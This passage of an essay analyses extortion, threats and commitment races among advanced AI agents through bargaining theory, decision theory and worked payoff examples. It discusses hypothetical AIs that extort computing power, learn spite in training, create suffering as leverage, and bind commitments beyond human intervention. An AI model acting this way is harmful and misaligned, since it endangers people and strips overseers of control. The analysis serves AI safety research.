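| Just under 10 | Targets that would lose 10 | Just under 6.7 | 30% |
| More than 10 | Nobody | −1 | 100% |

The threatener gains more on average by demanding 9 than by demanding something every target would pay, so a rational threatener accepts a 30% chance of having to carry out the threat. When that happens, it loses 1 and the target loses 4, although both would have preferred a payment of 2. Demanding 9 would still be worthwhile if the threatener lost 7 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat. Fearon proves a more general result for states. Under broad conditions, a state that is unsure how much war would harm its opponent will make a demand that carries some risk of war, provided that the harm to itself would be small enough.

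The targets that refuse are the ones that mind the threatened act least. If the threat is to destroy property, this limits the harm, because the owner didn't value the property much. But if the threat is to create suffering and the target refuses because it gives suffering less weight, the threatener still creates as many miserable minds as it would have created to hurt a target that cared more.

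A target that would lose only 4 could tell the threatener so, but a target that would lose 10 has reason to claim the same. Fearon analyses a model in which one state can make an announcement, with no direct effect on payoffs, before the other makes its demand. As long as the demanding state doesn't choose at random, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. His example is July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would have said this even if it didn't intend to fight.

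A target might be more convincing if it let the threatener carry out part of the threat, to show how little it minds. But a target that would lose 10 from the full threat could save about 5 by getting the demand reduced from 9 to 4, so it would be willing to endure up to half of the threatened act to pass for one that would lose only 4. To prove itself, a target that really would lose only 4 would therefore have to endure about half the act, losing 2, and then lose almost 4 more by paying. It does better to refuse and lose 4. Fearon observes that states often demonstrate their resolve by doing things that create a real risk of war, such as mobilising troops, so these signals can make war more likely.

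The target can also be wrong about the threatener. If Alice has wired her button to go off automatically but can't show Bob the wiring, he may reasonably refuse and lose everything.

Private information also gives agents a reason to build a reputation. Even if Alice hasn't bound herself, spending $500 to press the button is a good investment if it persuades one later target to pay $1,000. Targets can also build a reputation by resisting. Fearon suggests that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose so that others will think them hard to subjugate.

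### Deals that nobody can guarantee

Agents with no secrets from each other may still fight if one of them would later have a reason to break a deal. Fearon's main example is a preventive war against a rising power. Suppose agents A and B are competing for something that yields 10 a year for ten years. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. B has an even chance of winning today, but after A's next upgrade, a year from now, B's chance will be only 10%.

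If B fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of the first year's 10. After that, 90 remains. B could expect to win 9 of this by fighting but would lose 10 in doing so, so A no longer has to offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10, so B attacks. An even split for all ten years would give each side 50, which is better than the 40 that each expects from fighting, but A cannot bind itself to honour the split once it is stronger. As Fearon points out, B attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack.

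This problem could be serious for AI systems, whose abilities may change much faster than the military strength of states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that continual and sometimes abrupt improvements in AI would make it hard for AI systems and humans to agree on a lasting peace, particularly if the systems can improve themselves. Two AI systems that improve at different rates would have the same difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

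A similar problem can cause a target to refuse extortion. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland from the Finnish government, which was reluctant partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to convincingly promise otherwise may have contributed to a war both sides wanted to avoid. An AI system that demands computing power may likewise become better at extortion each time a target gives in. A target that would gladly give in once to prevent suffering might refuse because it expects a bigger demand next month. The threatener would then gain from a believable promise to stop, but it may have no way to make one.

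Goldstein discusses a further commitment problem, about how far a conflict goes once it has started. Human enemies have sometimes spared civilians, cities or prisoners because both sides have them and each can expect the other to respect the same limit. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, so there may be no obvious limit. If so, two sides that both wanted to keep sentient minds out of a conflict might struggle to agree on which minds to spare.

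### How AI agents might do better than states

AI systems may be able to prove their commitments in ways that governments can't. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could make copies of themselves and let each other inspect the copies until each understood what the other had committed to. They could also use a "value handshake", jointly building a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other to keep its word.

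Letting targets prove how much they would lose can sometimes be enough to end secrecy. In the numerical example, a target that would lose only 4 has a reason to prove it if the threatener would then ask for a little less than 4. Once the tough targets do this, the threatener can infer that any target that stays silent would lose 10. Economists call this unravelling. With more types of target, the toughest disclose first, then the next toughest, and so on until the threatener can identify all of them.

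*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which unravelling fails. One country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. If it lets inspectors assess its army, they will also discover the weak point, and the first country can then attack there. Without inspectors, the first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by guessing the wrong place than it would gain by guessing the right one. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, receive an offer meant for a weak one and go to war.

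DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a solution. The second country reveals its secrets only if the first has already committed to a particular agreement, which includes not exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if agents can make such commitments, there are equilibria without waste, even when ordinary disclosure would fail. An agent that breaks the agreement learns nothing, and the others punish it.

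They also show how computer programs could do this by reading each other's code. The simplest such program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so even a trivial difference would prevent two programs from cooperating. A more flexible program could simulate the other to see whether it cooperates, but the other might be simulating the first, and so on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton break the loop by giving each program a small probability of disclosing its information and cooperating unconditionally. This makes the programs slightly exploitable, but if the probability is 1%, their result limits a cheat's gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

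One proposal for protecting secrets in practice is for agents to put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

All this could remove the need to carry out threats, but it wouldn't necessarily help the targets. In the numerical example, a threatener that knew what each target would lose could demand just under 10 or just under 4 accordingly, and every target would give in. It would receive almost 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average, compared with at most 6.7 when it had to guess. Extortion would become more profitable, so more agents might take it up. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem guarantees that a peaceful outcome is available, but not that it is fair or that the agents will choose it. The target can try to make its disclosure conditional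 on a lower demand, but the threatener can equally insist on a higher one.

### Why they might fail anyway

Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might not solve these problems in time, or at all. Two concern the early stages of an AI takeoff, the transition to AI systems far more capable than humans, when several systems may be competing. First, it could be slow and difficult for an agent to make itself transparent or to design a more transparent successor. Second, an agent that spent its time on this might fall fatally behind a rival that spent the same time becoming more powerful.

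An AI system might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before it could redesign itself, inspect an opponent or anticipate conflicts by examining its own reasoning. It would then be much more dangerous than humans but little better at proving its intentions or committing to peace.

Limits on computation could keep even very advanced agents from predicting whether an opponent would fight. Whether a vast AI civilisation would fight over something may depend on so many details that no short proof could establish it. An opponent might have to run computationally demanding simulations to find out, and might still be unable to check that the details it had received were real.

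The early problems seem more likely than the computational ones, but they would less clearly lead to suffering on a cosmic scale. An AI system that has only just learned to start wars probably can't run 10^21 minds. Its mistakes would matter on that scale mainly if their effects lasted, for instance because it bound its successors to carry out a threat. Computational limits could affect agents that already control whole star systems, but it is hard to say now how tight those limits will be.

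DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present AI system or human institution has as much transparency and commitment as their framework requires. They also warn that AI systems from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. A neural network's commitments may be spread across its parameters, and an agent that shows its code still has to prove that it runs that code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations.

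Partial progress could increase the harm from threats. Suppose ten threateners can bind themselves, and each faces a target like the one in the numerical example. On average, three will carry out their threats. If better technology allows twenty to bind themselves but doesn't help targets prove what they would lose, six will. Clifton argues that more credible commitments could embolden agents to commit to threats more often, and says the Center's internal modelling supports this. Outsiders can't easily assess that modelling, but the mechanism is plausible. Threats would become less harmful overall only if disclosure improved enough to offset the additional attempts.

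### Agents that hardly mind a conflict

The explanations so far assume that conflict is bad for everyone involved. Clifton also considers agents with conflict-prone preferences, which leave fewer settlements that the agents prefer to conflict. A taste for risk is one example, since an agent that likes gambling may prefer a chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. Spite is another. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count an agent as spiteful only if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others as an end in itself.

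The effect of spite depends on its strength. If the threatener counts each unit of the target's loss as a gain of w, then carrying out the threat against the target that would lose 10 is worth 10w − 1 to the threatener. A payment of x is worth x + wx, because it enriches the threatener and also hurts the target. The threatener prefers the payment to carrying out the threat if x is greater than (10w − 1)/(1 + w).

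| Weight on the target's loss (w) | Lowest payment the threatener prefers to execution | Width of the range both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

A threatener without spite would even give up as much as 1 to avoid carrying out the threat. The range narrows as the weight on spite increases, but it disappears only if the threatener cares about nothing except hurting the target, which Clifton calls pure spite.

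The other extreme is unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but the settlement it prefers. If two such agents want different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. Clifton thinks pure spite and complete unforgivingness are quite unlikely on the face of it, because they are the ends of a spectrum. That seems right, but it is an initial judgement, and Clifton doesn't estimate how common these preferences are.

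Much weaker spite could still matter, because it can make a threat believable without any commitment. Once the target has refused, a threatener that hasn't bound itself will go ahead if w is greater than its own cost divided by the target's loss. This threshold is 1/10 in the example and 1/20 for Alice, who can destroy $10,000 for $500. The more damage a threat does for its cost, the less spite it takes for the threatener to want to carry it out. A deal may still be possible, since the threatener may prefer to be paid, but if negotiations fail for some other reason, it will want to carry out the threat.

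Training could produce such preferences by rewarding agents for doing better than others. Suppose an agent can do something that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. If training rewards the agent's own score, it should learn not to do this. But if training keeps whichever of the two agents scores higher, the act helps the agent, because it gains 2 points on its rival. Biologists have proposed similar selection pressures to explain how spite evolved. The advantage shrinks when there are more contestants. With a hundred others, the agent would gain 2 points on the one it hurt but lose 1 point relative to each of the rest.

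An agent trained this way might learn to hurt rivals during the contest without coming to want this for its own sake. Researchers would need to know whether it had come to want this before they could predict how it would behave as a negotiator. Clifton suggests identifying and removing training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences, so long as this doesn't make the agents less competitive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* considers the related problem of how to reward the results of tournaments between strategies without giving contestants a reason to be spiteful.

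Unforgivingness could survive selection for a different reason. Clifton cites a bargaining model by the economists Abreu and Sethi, in which a group of inflexible agents can persist in a population if being more rational carries a penalty. Agents that always insist on their terms don't have to work out when to compromise.

AI systems could also learn conflict-prone preferences from people. Negotiators often make what psychologists call the fixed-pie error, assuming that whatever the other side gains, they must lose, even when both could gain. An AI system that watched someone turn down a good deal for this reason might conclude that the person wanted the other side to do badly, and then bargain spitefully on their behalf. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that spite might come with other malevolent traits in AI systems, since such traits tend to occur together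 in humans. This is more speculative, because the correlation may come from human evolution and might not hold in AI systems.

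## Commitment races

Two agents that dislike conflict and know each other's payoffs may still carry out threats if each commits itself before learning what the other has done. The usual illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves. Swerving alone is embarrassing, and crashing is far worse. Each driver should therefore do the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

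In Chicken, one driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. The other driver then knows that swerving is the only way to avoid a crash. Alice would gain the same advantage over Bob by wiring her button. But in Chicken both drivers can throw out their steering wheels, and if they do so at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

Extortion becomes a commitment race when both the threatener and the target can bind themselves. Each wants to commit first, the threatener to carrying out the threat if the target refuses to pay, and the target to never paying. Whichever commits first should get its way. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

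### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could be under strong pressure to make binding commitments early, and that the results could be disastrous. His argument is about consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than usual to mean agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore history, such as whether they face a choice only because somebody else behaved badly.

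Kokotajlo calls consequentialist agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others create, so they give in to a credible threat unless the damage to their reputation would make giving in worse than resisting. Concern for reputation won't stop them from giving in if a single encounter matters enough or reputation matters little.

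When two of these agents meet, each will adapt to any commitment it learns about and exploit the other's readiness to adapt. The one that commits first can therefore largely dictate what the other does, whether they are playing Chicken, making threats or dividing a pie.

Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. If one agent commits on Monday and the other commits on Tuesday without knowing what the first agent did, Monday's commitment has not influenced Tuesday's.

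Learning about the other side can weaken an agent's position. Suppose a driver plans to watch the other car and go straight only if it swerves. This plan rules out a crash, but an opponent who knows about it will go straight. Martín Soto, who has worked on this problem, points out that thinking can have the same effect as watching. An agent that reasons carefully about its opponent may foresee the opponent's commitment, and if it would rather yield than crash, it will give in. The agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very much.

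Hasty commitments can conflict even if both agents mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

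These two ideas of fairness can lead to different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, they get nothing if they disagree, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, because that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets the same fraction, two-thirds, of its maximum. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 67, and B has committed to fight unless it gets 50, they will fight even though each demanded only what it considered fair.

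Kokotajlo considers the objection that a dangerous AI would be too clever to make such commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit applies early, when the AI may not yet be clever in the relevant ways. Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight destructive wars over them. But people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He notes that this could have gone badly if she had been able to commit herself to it.

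Commenters on the essay also objected that a driver can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out the steering wheel, since the tactic works only if the driver sees it. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver must then act on what they already believe. Two blindfolded drivers who each believe the other will probably swerve will still crash.

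Another commenter thought that bargaining position matters much less than raw power, because a weak agent can't do enough harm to win large concessions from a strong one. On this view, races matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating. The commenter considered both unlikely. The second is the condition under which Forethought thinks threats could destroy most of the future's value, so anyone who finds it plausible should take races more seriously than the commenter did.

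Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and said that disastrous commitments were not the default outcome. By September 2020, though, he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

### Two AIs that each demand 60%

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a version of the problem for AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has locked in. Both may therefore make this commitment before either sees that the other has done the same.

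The Center gives no payoffs, so suppose that the resource is worth 100, that an AI that demands only 40 always gets it, and that if both AIs demand 60, they end up in a conflict and each lose 100.

| | The other demands 40 | The other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 60 | 60 | −100 |

Let p be the probability an AI assigns to the other AI demanding 60. Demanding 60 is then worth 60(1 − p) − 100p = 60 − 160p on average, which is more than 40 if p is below 12.5%.

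If both AIs put p at 10%, each expects to get 44 on average by demanding 60, so both demand 60. Conflict is then certain, though each thought there was a 90% chance of avoiding it. Both did the arithmetic correctly but underestimated the chance that the other would also demand 60.

Better estimates would make collisions much rarer. In one equilibrium of the game, each AI demands 60 one time in eight and correctly expects the other to do the same, so they collide only about 1.6% of the time. But agents that hurry to commit before learning about each other have little chance to get their estimates right. If half of all AIs put the probability that the other will demand 60 below 12.5%, and therefore demand 60 themselves, two AIs that meet at random will collide a quarter of the time.

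Agents are more cautious when they would lose more in a conflict. If each AI would lose 1,000, demanding 60 would make sense only if p was below about 2%. If each would lose 10, the cut-off would be about 29%. However, an agent is deterred only by harm that it minds. If an AI that is indifferent to suffering backs its demand with a threat to create suffering, it is deterred by the resources it would use and by whatever the other side would do to it, but not by the suffering itself.

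Racing also makes it more likely that both AIs will commit before either can verify the other's commitment. Suppose that verification takes an hour and that each AI will lock in a demand for 60 unless it has verified that the other has already done so. If each picks a random moment within a ten-hour period, both will lock in their demands 19% of the time. If the pressure to go first shortens that period to two hours, this rises to 75%.

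### Why greater credibility doesn't help

The ability to make credible commitments is often proposed as a way to overcome distrust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls it a natural solution, because agents could bind themselves to cooperate, but warns that incompatible commitments could lead to a commitment race.

In the example, both demands are already perfectly credible. If the AIs had been able to break their commitments, they might have backed down when they discovered that their demands conflicted. Credibility also creates the incentive to race, since an AI gains nothing by locking in a demand that nobody will believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that a commitment may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate such decisions to AI agents. In a network of many agents, a few triggered commitments could set off others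 and do far more damage.

Faster verification would help AIs that are already in contact and willing to check each other's commitments, because the AI that commits second would see the first one's demand before making its own. It would not help Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which bound themselves years before they met, or an agent that refuses to check because it doesn't want the other's commitment to influence it.

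Each AI could also demand 60 but promise to settle for 40 if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. Two AIs that made this promise would avoid conflict. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might expect others to exploit such a promise by making high demands, and so keep its commitment unconditional.

If one AI has a firm demand and the other has promised to back down, the first gets 60 and the second gets 40. If both have made the promise, they get 40 each, and if both have firm demands, they lose 100 each. These are the same payoffs as in the table, with a firm demand replacing the demand for 60 and a revocable demand replacing the demand for 40, so the AIs are still playing Chicken, but now over whether to make the promise.

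An AI could instead promise to back down only if the other agent has made the same promise. Other agents can't exploit this promise, but the AI will still end up in conflict with any agent that has already committed to a firm demand.

### Updateless decision theory

Kokotajlo's cowards give in because, once they know about a commitment, giving in has the best consequences from then on. Some researchers think agents with a better theory of rational choice wouldn't do this. According to updateless decision theory, first proposed by Wei Dai, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it received its current information.

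The standard example involves a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid up on heads. An agent that has seen the coin land heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, even if it never bound itself to do so.

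When such an agent receives a threat, it follows the policy for dealing with threats that would have looked best beforehand. If threateners can predict its policy, the best one may be to refuse, and the agent will then refuse even when giving in would now be better for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents can share $10. The first names its share, and if the second refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky, as the second agent, considers $5 each fair. If the first agent has committed to demanding $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would earn slightly less than $5 on average. Committing earlier wouldn't help the first agent, because he would accept any demand above $5 just rarely enough that it earns less than $5 on average, regardless of when the commitment was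 made.

The rule requires fewer refusals when conflict would do more harm to the AI making the demand. In the 60% example, if conflict would leave that AI with a loss of 100, the other AI would only have to refuse a little more than one time in sixteen to make demanding 60 worth less on average than an even split.

Yudkowsky also says that updateless agents don't need to be afraid of information, because they will respond to whatever they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted.

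Soto thinks this only moves the problem to the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that initially expects others will probably give way to a stubborn opponent may find that its best policy is to demand 60 whatever it learns. It will stick to that demand even after learning that the other agent has adopted the same policy. The more faithfully it follows its original policy, the less it can benefit from learning that its initial beliefs were wrong. It could instead use some information and ignore the rest, but its initial beliefs would also determine which information it considered safe.

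Soto has a similar objection to Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair demands. Another agent could adopt a rule of punishing anyone who insists on $5, so that accepting its own idea of fairness becomes more profitable. Yudkowsky replies that a smart agent would ignore such attempts, and that anyone who made them would gain nothing. Soto answers that the agent that refuses also loses money, and that he has seen no good reason to expect most superintelligences to share one idea of fairness.

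Kokotajlo accepts that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he is less sure that developers will build such agents. Under standard theories of rationality, an agent should respond in the best way to what others do, which is how his cowards behave, and an AI might pick up such a theory early in its development. He also regards becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, which agents would have reason to do as soon as possible. When he first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise counts a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

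Under Yudkowsky's rule, occasional refusals can make early commitment unprofitable. But these refusals prevent excessive demands only if the other side foresees them, and an agent in a commitment race may have bound itself before considering how anyone would respond. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to resolve this basic structural problem, and that he was describing properties a solution would need. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

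People who reject the claim that superintelligence will solve the problem don't necessarily expect disaster. Kokotajlo thinks that if AIs as good at cooperating as humans took over the world, they would most likely squabble, perhaps fight now and then, and eventually form a stable society. He also notes that aggressive commitments become less attractive as more agents are known to resist them. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. Soto is more pessimistic and sees a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same approach to updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races.

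### Proposed fixes

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has worked out a good way to bargain. This would let it keep learning about game theory without learning the facts that might make it give in. But an agent that studies bargaining in general will also learn something about what its opponents are likely to do.

The boomerang protocol, a proposal developed with Clifton as a mentor, would instead impose a mandatory delay. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a public ledger or one run by an international body, and no commitment would become binding until a fixed time had passed. Suppose the delay is one minute, and Alice and Bob are playing Chicken:

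1. Alice registers a commitment to go straight. A second later, before he has seen hers, Bob registers one too.
2. During the delay, each decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. They submit their decisions in scrambled form, which prevents them from changing their minds without revealing what they decided.
3. Because Bob registered second, the system lets him make his decision depend on Alice's. He chooses to withdraw if she doesn't.
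4. After the delay, they reveal their decisions. Alice has kept her commitment, so Bob's lapses and he swerves.

Anyone who discovers a decision early can cancel the commitment. This rule is supposed to stop Alice from frightening Bob by announcing that she will never withdraw. Another rule lets the two replace their first, hurried commitments with something better. For example, both could stop their cars, and Bob could pay Alice a small sum for giving up her advantage.

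The protocol still rewards whoever registers first, but it aims to confine the race to the very beginning and give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Bob could also go straight even when the rules let him back down, either because he hopes Alice will give way or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. And Alice could get around the secrecy rule by announcing her decision and paying a trusted third party to scramble and submit it, so that she never possesses the proof that would let Bob cancel her commitment.

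The most serious weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that agents might make binding commitments outside the system. The system would work only if nearly everyone used it and commitments made elsewhere were harder to believe. It would be useless against a commitment that developers had built into an AI before it joined, or between agents that shared no system.

A more optimistic essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, appeared in April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Its main claim is that agents have no reason to hurry in acausal bargaining, where agents that can't communicate influence each other by predicting or simulating what the other would do. An agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before simulating the other and doesn't become too complex for the other to simulate.

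Two agents that commit without observing each other may still claim more than the whole between them, so the essay also proposes graded punishments. Suppose that each claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other, but they converge, leaving each side with 47%. The extra punishment discourages an agent from claiming 70% in case the other has asked for only 30%.

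By the same rule, two AIs that each demanded 60% would end up with 20% each. That is much better than losing 100, but it also makes a high demand less risky, so collisions could become much more common. If a collision leaves an AI with 20 instead of −100, demanding 60 beats demanding 40 whenever p is below 50%, compared with 12.5% before.

On 13 April 2025, a day after publishing the essay, its author put the chance that the solution would work at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced before committing. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do well to add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. Giving in would avoid a conflict, and the exception can't have encouraged such opponents to bind themselves, since they didn't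 know about it. But if agents reason this way, opponents that blindly bind themselves to extreme demands will win, and the race may start again.

The author still thought that graded punishments might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers the general dynamics of commitment races hard to influence reliably. Much of its work is on limiting the damage after agents have made incompatible demands, for instance by having them agree in advance to renegotiate.

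## Refusing to give in

If a target would never give in, a threatener gains nothing by committing first. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined people who can see each other's dispositions. One of them becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, and he can then enslave anyone who gives in. Parfit's answer was to become a threat-ignorer. A threat-fulfiller won't threaten someone he can see will ignore him, because he would then have to carry out the threat to his own detriment.

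Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody threatens a rock, because a rock can't respond by paying. If being able to respond to threats leaves an agent worse off than a rock, it should behave like a rock when threatened, but stay flexible when offered a trade. In the button example, threatening a Bob who will never pay is worth −$500 to Alice, so she leaves him alone.

For extortion, this is close to true by definition. It is harder to say whether most threats that AI agents face would be of this kind. For refusal to work, the threatener has to believe the target will refuse before it commits to the threat, and it has to gain nothing from carrying the threat out. The target also has to be able to tell a threat from a hard bargain. Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how far, and under what circumstances, a commitment not to give in can counter extortion.

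### Whether the threatener knows

Every target has a reason to say that it will never give in, even if it would do so immediately. A target can be more convincing if it would lose more by giving in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which would lose credibility by paying a ransom to terrorists because its public policy is never to do so. A target that is unable to give in is even more convincing. Baumann asks whether someone could check if an agent is being extorted before allowing it to transfer money. This might work for bank transfers, but it would be harder to stop an AI system from doing a threatener a favour.

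If AI agents can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly, it seems that nobody should carry out a threat. Either the threatener foresees that the target will give in, or it foresees a refusal and doesn't make the threat. But this doesn't settle which side backs down. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener would verifiably commit to carrying out the threat, and that the target would foresee this and give in. Being easy to predict may even be an advantage. If an AI system can predict a human perfectly but the human can't predict the AI, only the human can make a commitment that the other side can verify.

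A commenter on *Research priorities for preventing threats* notes that an agent could commit to threatening others whether or not they have committed to refusing, and make this credible by not reading their code. This can be profitable. If 60% of targets pay, Alice makes an average of $400 per threat by threatening everyone without checking, but she also carries out 40 of every 100 threats, all against people who refused.

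The same happens when a threatener committed before it learned of the refusal, as in a commitment race. Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, but adds that others may still harm it.

Refusing to give in is also dangerous when the threatener makes a mistake. In Parfit's story, two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow it up. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. One day the other man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that particular threat, since doing so was disastrous for him and better for no one. A follower of updateless decision theory might defend the refusal as part of the best policy, even though it kills both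 men.

### A threatener with an audience

Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, describes a threatener with twenty targets. If one resists, the threatener can carry out the threat against it to keep the other nineteen compliant. The threatener may even want one target to resist, because it then has to carry out only one threat to get full compliance from the other nineteen, when it might otherwise get grudging, partial compliance from all twenty.

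Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty people, and pressing a button to carry out a threat costs her $500. If one person refuses, she presses the button, and the other nineteen then pay in full, she makes $18,500. To make as much without pressing a button, she would need an average of $925 from each of the twenty. Someone known to refuse may be an especially good person to make an example of because, as Armstrong points out, carrying out a threat when it arguably makes no sense is strong evidence that the threatener will carry out others.

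Armstrong's conclusions depend on how many threateners and targets there are.

| Threateners | Targets | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No best policy, and much depends on individual decisions, as in the Cold War |
| One | Many | Extortion is effective and hard to resist |
| Many | One | Refusal works well, because paying would attract other threateners and there are no other targets to impress |
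| Many | Many | Several stable patterns are possible, and agents may attack for reasons unrelated to the particular target |

A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is in the third situation. But even when there is only one target, carrying out part of a threat can sometimes convince that target that the rest is serious. A commenter notes that a blackmailer with a set of compromising photos can release one to show that the others will follow.

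Baumann expects that carrying out threats would harm the threatener's reputation more often than it would help, though he says this is far from clear. Others may become less cooperative, and the victim won't want to trade with the threatener again. This reputational harm matters most when others can refuse to deal with the threatener, whereas the targets in Armstrong's example can't get away.

If everyone watching would also refuse, Alice would have no reason to make an example of anyone. But making an example of one target is worthwhile for her if it persuades even one other to give in. A policy of refusing therefore protects an agent from being made an example of only if nearly all of her other potential targets have it too. Each target is tempted to give in for its own safety and leave those who refuse to be made examples of.

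Threateners may also punish agents for becoming refusers. Baumann calls a change in the target "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats against the target less attractive, as a firm commitment never to give in would. Such changes leave threateners worse off, so threateners have a reason to discourage them. They would aim the punishment at what the agent really values, because that could deter it while it is still deciding whether to change. If the agent cares about suffering, the punishment might be to cause more of it.

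Baumann says this is "not a knock-down argument" and that threatener-hostile measures may still prove valuable. Once an agent has become a refuser, punishing it uses up the threatener's resources and gains nothing from that agent. The threatener has reason to do it only as a warning to others who are still deciding, or because it had already committed to doing so. When an AI is built as a refuser, its developers make the decision, and a threatener could try to deter them. The worry is therefore serious mainly where refusal is still spreading. It is also one reason Baumann is interested in threatener-neutral measures, which leave threats as attractive as before.

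### Threateners that want to do harm

Refusal doesn't deter a threatener that gains from carrying out the threat. As calculated earlier, Alice would press the button without any commitment if she valued each dollar of Bob's loss at more than five cents. At six cents, pressing it is worth $600 − $500 = $100 to her. She would still prefer a payment of $1,000, so Bob could stop her by paying. But if she knows from his reputation that he never pays, she will press the button.

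Refusal works best against calculating agents that would lose by carrying out their threats, and it does little against those that enjoy doing harm. That doesn't mean the target should pay spiteful agents, since paying might attract more of them.

### Telling threats from hard bargaining

An agent that refused to yield to any pressure would miss out on many good deals, so it needs a way to recognise threats, and looking at the payoffs alone isn't enough. Yudkowsky gives the example of buying a work of art from someone who would gain $1 million from the sale and values their life at $1 billion. The seller's average loss is the same from a 10% chance that the buyer walks away as from a 0.01% chance that the buyer shoots them. He argues that the two call for different responses, because people are glad to have the chance to trade but would prefer never to have encountered an extortionist.

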